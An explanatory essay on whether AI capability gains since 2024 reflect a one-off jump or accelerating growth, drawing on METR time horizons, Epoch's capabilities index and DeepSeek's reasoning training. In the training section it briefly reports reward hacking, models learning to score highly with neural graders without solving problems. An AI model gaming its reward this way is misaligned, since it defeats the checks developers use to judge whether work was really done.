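# Reasoning models, coding agents and the recent jumps in AI capability: one-off steps or continued exponential growth?

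## What is the difference between a jump, a faster trend and exponential growth?

An AI system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can complete. Researchers track it by testing each new system. Several measures began to rise faster in 2024, at about the time the first reasoning models appeared, and some sped up again after coding agents came into wide use in late 2025. Some careful people think this is a one-off gain, after which progress will return to its old pace. Others think the faster pace will last, or that AI is starting to speed up the development of better AI. These interpretations lead to very different forecasts from much the same data.

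### The systems

A language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which developers set by training.

Pretraining is the first large stage of that work. Developers run a huge amount of text and code through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make the correct next token slightly more likely each time. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has had no practice at completing tasks.

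In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm makes the behaviour that led to better scores more likely. When a program can score the attempts, for example by running tests on code or checking a sum against its known answer, the task is "verifiable" and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The first were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024. The label covers several changes at once. Epoch AI pointed out in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and the written-out working all arrived within the same few months.

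A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read, write, run and correct code over many steps. The software that supplies the tools, memory and loop is called the scaffold. In the simplest scaffolds, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

Training compute is the computation used to make a model, and inference compute is the computation used each time the model runs. Reasoning models and agents both use far more inference compute than a chatbot that answers straight away, so a developer can now increase capability by adding either kind of compute.

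### The time horizon

A long trend line for AI progress is hard to draw because AI systems learn to ace each benchmark (a fixed test of AI ability) within a year or two. Researchers then replace it with a harder one, and the new scores do not connect to the old. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from Second Thoughts, described the result as a series of short curves with nothing to draw a long line through.

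METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem by using human working time as the common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds. For example, picking out which of four files is a shell script takes about three seconds. One mid-length task takes 56 minutes and involves working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a program to do it. The longest tasks take many hours.

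Next they paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks they had no usable human times, so they estimated the length.

Then each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. To those results they fitted a logistic curve:

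p = σ( β · (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted separately for each agent. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is zero. This happens when t = h, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which implies a β of a little under 0.9. With that β, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20% of the time on five-hour tasks.

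The last step is to plot the horizon of each frontier model (the best available at the time) against its release date. In METR's (2026) long-run estimate, the frontier horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several common misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The two hours are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced team member would need less time. Success "half the time" is an average over uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always passed roughly a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest.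 A thousand one-hour problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, took another route and stitched existing benchmarks together. Its index, the ECI, rests on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The current formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

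score of model m on benchmark b = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) )

with the same σ as before. C_m is the ability of the model, and this is the number Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark. When the two are equal the model should score 50%. The slope α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's example both have a difficulty of 145.4. On the one with a slope of 0.08 a model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from an expected 20% to an expected 80%, and on the one with a slope of 0.21 it needs about 13.

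The models' abilities and the tests' difficulties are unknown at the start, so the fit estimates them together from a large table of scores. This works because different models have taken some of the same tests. Suppose one model scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while a second model has taken only the hard test and scored 60%. The first model's results show how far apart the tests are in difficulty, which is enough to place the second model on the same scale. Epoch AI fits the table using Bayesian methods, which give a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each model.

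METR and Epoch AI measure task difficulty differently. Kwa and colleagues based it on how long a task takes humans, so METR's horizon is in minutes. Epoch AI infers difficulty from how the models perform, so the ECI has no natural unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, shows why. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding 100 to every ability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. This means that "15 points a year" means nothing on its own, but a ratio between two rates is meaningful, such as a doubling from 7 points a year to 14.

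### Exponential on which scale?

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If h₀ is the horizon at the start and T the doubling time, then after t months

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/T), and so log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/T

The second version is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. Exponential growth in hours is equivalent to a straight line in the logarithm of hours, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

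The ECI is designed to be linear, so ten points should count for as much at 140 as at 100. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models, at 14 points a year. The same rise would mean exponential growth in METR's horizon. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index was new (the earlier fit by Ho and colleagues implies about 4.5). At 5 points per doubling, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, which makes the horizon about seven times longer each year. On the benchmark with difficulty 145.4 and slope 0.21, the same rise means the best model should score about 5% a year before the frontier reaches that difficulty, 50% when it does, and 95% a year later.

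The same progress thus appears as a straight line on the index, an exponential curve in hours and an S-curve in percentage correct. Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale chosen, and none of these scales measures usefulness directly. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) warned that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation.

Steady exponential growth in the horizon therefore means that the trend has not changed. If progress speeds up, the line on a logarithmic plot shifts or bends.

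### Four shapes

Let y(t) be the quantity that had been rising in a straight line, either the ECI or log₂ of the horizon. The old trend is y = a + b·t, and it changes at time t₀.

With a *level jump*, the trend after t₀ is

y = a + b·t + J

The slope b stays the same. On the logarithmic scale, J = 2 is a fourfold gain, so the horizon is permanently four times longer than it would otherwise have been. If the doubling time is seven months, every later milestone arrives 14 months early.

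With a *slope change*, it is

y = a + b·t + c·(t − t₀), with c above zero

The new trend's lead over the old one is zero at the breakpoint, t₀, and then grows without limit. Compared with the old trend, distant milestones therefore arrive earlier by a much larger margin than near ones.

A *rate that keeps rising* has no single break. The simplest formula is y = a + b·t + c·t², and Epoch AI has also tried steeper ones, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. Each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings fit into 70 months.

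There are two arguments for expecting faster-than-exponential growth. One is that AI may come to do AI research, so that progress speeds up further progress. The other comes from the definition of the measure. Kwa and colleagues noted that a system able to do every task a human expert can, however long, has an infinite time horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. They added that an infinite horizon would not make the system all-powerful. On this argument, growth in the horizon could accelerate even if research did not, but the argument doesn't establish when. METR called it a good argument and observed that, in the AI Futures timelines model (a public forecast of when AI will automate coding), the assumed strength of this effect can move the forecast date between 2028 and 2050.

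An *S-curve* approaches a ceiling L:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k·(t − m)))

Growth is fastest at the midpoint m and slows after it. If forecasters apply the formula to the horizon in hours instead of its logarithm, the early part of the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the pure exponential that matches its early growth is only about 11% higher. METR has declined to fit S-curves to its data because small differences in the early points lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

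A jump and a faster trend can occur together. One of the fits Epoch AI tested uses separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows for both a jump and a change in slope. A series of jumps can also look like a steady trend. If developers found a new technique worth a fourfold gain every 14 months and nothing improved in between, the long-run record would show a doubling every seven months. Calling a gain "one-off" is therefore partly a prediction that no gain of similar size will follow.

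### Two cases that look alike

Suppose the frontier horizon is 10 minutes and has been doubling every seven months. In case A, a new training method immediately quadruples the horizon, which then goes back to doubling every seven months. In case B, there is no jump, but the horizon starts doubling every four months.

| Months after the change | Case A: jump, then old pace | Case B: no jump, faster pace |
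|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 6 | 1.2 hours | 28 minutes |
| 12 | 2.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 18.7 | 4.2 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 24 | 7.2 hours | 10.7 hours |
| 36 | about 24 hours | about 85 hours |

The lines cross where 40 · 2^(t/7) = 10 · 2^(t/4), at about 18.7 months. From month 9 to month 28, neither is more than twice the other. METR's historical error bars on a single model are also about a factor of two in each direction, and METR described the recent ones as worse.

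The example resembles real measurements. Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. For Claude Opus 4.5, released about 18 months later, METR's first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. These two estimates alone are consistent with either case.

Average doubling times make the two cases even harder to tell apart. Between the 10 minutes just before the change and the 4.2 hours at the crossing, the average doubling time is four months in both cases, although growth in case A was that fast only on the first day. By month 36, the average since the change has lengthened to about five months in case A but is still four in case B.

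Comparing the slopes after the change, and ignoring the levels, would separate the cases if there were enough models. Between months 9 and 28, the horizon doubles about 2.7 times in case A and about 4.7 times in case B. Kwa and colleagues trusted their slopes more than their individual readings, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's score in the same direction. But there are few frontier releases. Kwa and colleagues had only seven for 2024 and early 2025, and said they had low confidence in a trend based on those alone.

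Simulations point to the same difficulty. Ho and colleagues built a detector that fits two joined lines to index scores and checks whether the second is steeper. When all the simulated models began improving twice as fast, it detected the change within two or three months under moderate noise. On average, it also reported a speed-up in 38% of the simulations that had none. The test involved telling a change in slope from no change, which is easier than telling A from B.

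The choice between the cases matters a good deal to a forecaster. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculated that AI would reach month-long tasks (167 working hours) in about 4.8 years. An error of a factor of two in the starting horizon moves that date by 0.6 years, while the same error in the doubling time can move it by 4.8 years. In the example above, case B reaches the month-long mark after 40 months and case A after 56. A forecaster who waits until the two cases differ by more than a factor of two will wait until month 28, only a year before AI reaches the mark if case B is true.

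## Did measured progress speed up, and when?

Most long-running measures of AI capability began to rise faster in 2024. Estimates of the new pace range from 40% faster to about three times as fast, depending on the measure, the starting date and the type of curve fitted to the data. It is less clear whether progress sped up again in 2026. The broadest public index shows no second speed-up, but internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, show one.

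### METR's time horizons

METR has tested models on two sets of tasks, one from March 2025 and a larger one from January 2026. It used the larger set to re-estimate the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The table gives 50% horizons on both sets, with confidence intervals for the newer one. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 2025 tasks | 2026 tasks | Interval, 2026 tasks |
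|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 min | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
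| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

(The January values predate a correction of March 2026 that lowered some recent ones, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the rows above it.)

The speedup is visible without fitting a curve. On the 2026 tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 5 minutes, about half a doubling, in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It then doubled six times in the 18 months between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5.

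People quote very different doubling times for this series. Three common ones are seven months, four months and 89 days, and all of them come from METR:

| Models included | 2025 tasks | 2026 tasks | Growth per year, 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Most of the spread comes from the starting date. On the 2025 tasks, GPT-4's horizon was about nine times that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. A trend line that starts in 2019 averages over that leap, the quiet year after it and the fast growth since. A line from 2023 starts at the high level GPT-4 reached and still includes the quiet year. A line from 2024 is steeper because it starts near the end of the quiet year, when the frontier was low relative to the long-run trend. METR gave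 confidence intervals for the longer periods but none for the period since 2024.

But choosing a low starting point does not explain the whole speed-up. The horizon still doubled about every 113 days in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, a period that began well after the quiet year.

The change in tasks also affected the trend. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones, which made the line steeper. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. If so, the 131-day figure (interval 107 to 161) and the 165-day figure (129 to 211) measure slightly different things,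 and their intervals overlap. The figure since 2019 barely changed, but METR had kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning them.

A small part of the difference comes from the software that runs the tests. When METR moved the old tasks to a new evaluation system, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, with no change to the model.

The success rate can also change the doubling time. From METR's logistic curve, the 80% horizon is

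h₈₀ = h₅₀ / 4^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the curve. If β is the same for every model, both horizons double at the same pace. If newer models have a flatter curve, because they sometimes manage very long tasks but still fail some short ones, the 80% horizon grows more slowly. A doubling time for one success rate therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was not much harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

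The frontier crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024. GPT-4o had a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes in May and o1 had one of 39 minutes in December, so some of the steepness in METR's series that year probably reflects the scale. But the horizon hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were both inside the easy stretch, so progress by this measure really was slow before mid-2024. The growth since o1 has taken place above 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty does rise roughly in line with the logarithm of human time.

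### The search for a break

Epoch AI's ECI, an index built from many benchmarks, allows a separate check. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and forward to December 2025, for a total of 149 models. It then fitted a trend to the 17 models that had set a new record when they came out.

The method was to fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, try 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and keep the date with the smallest total squared error. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

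Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more parameters, so Epoch AI compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both, with differences corresponding to odds of about 13 to 1 on AIC and about 6 to 1 on BIC. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. I think this is decent evidence of a break from 17 data points, but well short of conclusive.

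The size and date of the break are much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also cautioned in its newsletter against relying on ECI estimates from before 2023, which rest on few benchmark scores.

For METR's series, Epoch AI found a smaller and later change, a 40% acceleration in October 2024. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. METR's own doubling times on the same 2025 tasks, 196 days overall and 109 days since 2024, suggest a larger acceleration of about 80%. The difference is probably due partly to method. Epoch AI required its two trend lines to meet, whereas a line fitted only to the post-2024 models can start below the end of the earlier trend, and any jump within that period makes it steeper.

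### Eight curves and four measures

That analysis compared a single straight line only with a broken line, so it could not tell a sudden change from a gradual one. Epoch AI examined this question in its April 2026 study by comparing eight curves. The formulas give the score at time t, with METR's horizons again on a logarithmic scale.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
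| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest, with a jump allowed |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Pace rises, by an amount that depends on p |
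| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI applied them to four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons on the 2026 tasks, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing code for unusual machine-learning problems.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For METR's series, it first fitted each curve to the data up to January 2024 and compared the predictions with later models' results. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison, continuing to the end of the data. The starting point was June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main score was the typical error on models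 released in the following six months. Epoch AI chose that window in advance because it was long enough to test the forecasts but short enough for the limited record.

It also prepared the data in four ways. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record into a daily series. One of them drew a straight line between successive records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four.

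The ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics data all showed strong evidence of acceleration rather than a single linear trend. The curve that fit best across the three separated reasoning models from other models, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models.

Cross-validation can't correct for hindsight in the choice of curves to test. Epoch AI chose them in 2026, when everyone already knew that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have thought to include a split by model type.

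Epoch AI also could not rule out several of the smoothly accelerating curves. It checked how stable each ranking was by removing single models, or a tenth of the daily data, and rerunning the comparison. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns stayed in the set of best performers. On each measure, several faster-than-linear curves performed well.

A simple example shows why a sudden speed-up is hard to distinguish from a gradual one. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15 a year for the next two. The best-fitting quadratic stays within about 1.3 points of that broken line, which is less than the margin of error on most individual ECI scores. But the quadratic keeps getting steeper, and two years after the data end it is nearly 14 points above the broken line, or almost a year of progress at the faster rate. The two curves can therefore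 fit the existing data about equally well and still give very different forecasts for the near future.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line fit its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which would explain why progress on the test did not speed up. However, the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in trend could easily go undetected. The result is a reason to doubt that progress sped up everywhere, but it is weak evidence that progress on any particular skill did not.

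### Two lines on the ECI

Epoch AI fitted the two lines again with data up to 1 September 2026. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year. The line for non-reasoning models, which runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (February 2025), rises by 6 points a year. The non-reasoning slope is lower than the 8.3 in the earlier analysis at least partly because this series starts with GPT-4, omitting the jump from GPT-3.5.

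The fitted lines show both a jump and a steeper slope. On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview and o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals roughly nine months of progress at the old pace, or about one doubling of METR's horizon. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the non-reasoning line, extended to the same date, would have reached about 144. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that 18-point lead, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

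This calculation depends on extending the old line 15 months past its last data point. Epoch AI counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so there is no later non-reasoning record to compare the extended line with.

Progress along the old line was also uneven. The best non-reasoning model scored 126.2 in March 2023, 126.5 in February 2024 and 137.6 a year later. The 11-point gain in that last year came from non-reasoning models alone, which helps to explain why the search for a break placed it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. That timing makes it harder to attribute the whole speed-up to reasoning training.

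### Readings from 2026

The ECI shows no further acceleration up to June 2026. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both rates are just under 15 points a year. Claude Fable 5 was within one point of the straight trend line.

Progress looks more dramatic in METR's series. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. But Lee pointed out that Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on its ability, and he concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. The interval for its horizon, 5 to 66 hours, is too wide to show whether growth sped up. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, a doubling time of 196 days predicts 6.9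 hours for February 2026, 131 days predicts 7.8 and 89 days predicts 9.4, all within that interval. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described newer models as even harder to measure.

Companies have also begun to publish results from their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's curve applies to these tasks, and the midpoint of each range represents all the tasks in it, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling time of about five months. That is close to METR's rate since 2023. OpenAI's figures begin in March 2026, so they can't show whether the pace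 changed.

The same four percentages imply a flatter curve in October than in March. The 80% horizon would then have grown only from about 13 minutes to 16, although two points per date are very little data for that estimate. Progress on real work can therefore look much faster or slower depending on the success rate used. The estimate fits Naam's objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

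The clearest sign of a second speed-up comes from Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR, using internal data, found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own benchmark index (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Public scores show the same trend. On the ECI, Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. Some of the faster gain was catching up, since Anthropic began the second period three points behind GPT-5 and ended it with the record. One company can therefore speed up while the overall frontier keeps advancing at its old rate. The faster rate also depends on the end date. Anthropic's next two releases, in June and July, did not beat Claude Fable 5, and measuring to mid-August lowers the rate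 to about 18 points a year.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that public models alone could instead be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Outsiders can see plotted scores for some of those models but cannot test the models themselves.

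## How much of the 2024 speed-up came from reasoning models?

Reasoning models probably account for more of the 2024 speed-up than any other single change. By a rough estimate from the ECI, they contributed between half and two-thirds of the extra progress in the year to February 2025. Models without reasoning training also improved unusually fast that year, which still needs explaining. Separating the effects of the training method, the long answers and the extra computation per answer is even harder, because they depend on one another.

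### How reasoning training works

OpenAI published little about how it trained the first reasoning models. The best public account comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek began with an ordinary pretrained model. At each training step it took 32 questions in mathematics, coding and logic, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. A program scored all 512 answers for correctness. DeepSeek also rewarded answers that kept the working and the final answer in separate marked sections, but it did not reward the quality of the working. It decided against using a second neural network as a grader, because in large training runs models learn to get high marks from such graders without solving the problem (a failure known as reward hacking).

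The algorithm that turns scores into an update is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The standard earlier method trained an additional network to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the others to the same question, which is why, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually run it with many more answers per question. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

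Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The algorithm makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and each earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73. The table gives the other cases.

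| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. But if every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, pointed out that this happens most often on problems at the edge of a model's ability. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 85% of groups of 16 answers will contain no correct answer.

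The full objective, which the algorithm tries to maximise, also limits the size of each update:

average over the group of min( ρᵢ·Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·D

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between two limits, so making a good answer more likely brings no further benefit once ρᵢ reaches the upper limit. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

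DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Over that time the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, although the reward did not favour length, and it increasingly checked its earlier work and tried different approaches. This model, R1-Zero, produced working that was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for the released model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of readable working and then ran reinforcement learning in two stages.

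### Why longer working raises accuracy

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does more computation when it writes out longer reasoning. The written reasoning also stores intermediate results for later use and gives the model a chance to correct mistakes. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right 36% of the time. If checking raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, it gets all 20 right 82% of the time.

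DeepSeek's training run provides some direct evidence that allowing longer answers improves accuracy. At step 8,200, the company doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and average length jumped. But some of the written steps may not contribute to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make a model's final answer depend on the reasoning it writes.

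In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of o1, the company reported that accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. The returns to computation per answer are roughly logarithmic:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₂(tokens per answer)

Each doubling of the tokens adds the same number of percentage points, b, so each further gain of b points takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before. On one set of competition problems, a later reasoning model gained 28 points as its answers grew about 30 times longer, or 5.7 points per doubling. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the straight line is only the middle of an S-curve.

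One reason to expect this shape is that problems differ enormously in how much computation they need. If those needs are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in computation makes the same share of additional problems solvable. Generating many guesses and using a program to pick out the correct ones can produce the same curve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* therefore argued that OpenAI's published curve for o1 was hard to distinguish from brute force, though it guessed that o1 did better than brute force.

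### Training gains and inference gains

A developer can use reinforcement learning, long chains of working or high inference compute without using all three. The model in *DeepSeekMath* went through reinforcement learning in early 2024, but with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. A developer can also raise inference compute without lengthening the working. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME question many times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7% with no further training. The first reasoning models combined all three changes, so researchers have had to estimate their separate effects from public scores.

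Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that the whole gain was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. This was the central estimate across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, with a range from one to 100. Epoch fitted an S-curve relating a company's pretraining compute to its models' benchmark scores, and used it to estimate how much compute a non-reasoning model would need to match a reasoning model's score. It then divided that by the compute of the reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 performed as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times the compute. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported that the gains of 2025 had also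 come largely without larger training runs.

Epoch AI then tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer reasoning before each answer. It assumed that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Users can turn the newer model's extended reasoning off, so comparing its score in that mode with the older model's should isolate the effect of training. On this comparison, training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. Because the gain is expressed as a multiplier, a tenfold gain would split into two factors of about three.

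But even with extended reasoning turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the apparent gain from training came from longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this by plotting the newer model's accuracy against the logarithm of its tokens and extending the line back to the number of tokens the older model used. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that point is the gain from training. He attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

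| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Whether the gain came from training or from longer answers matters for forecasting, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. If most of the gain comes from answers that cost 30 times as much, developers can repeat that increase only a few times before the AI costs more than a person. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that the gains at a fixed answer length are too small to drive AI progress on their own.

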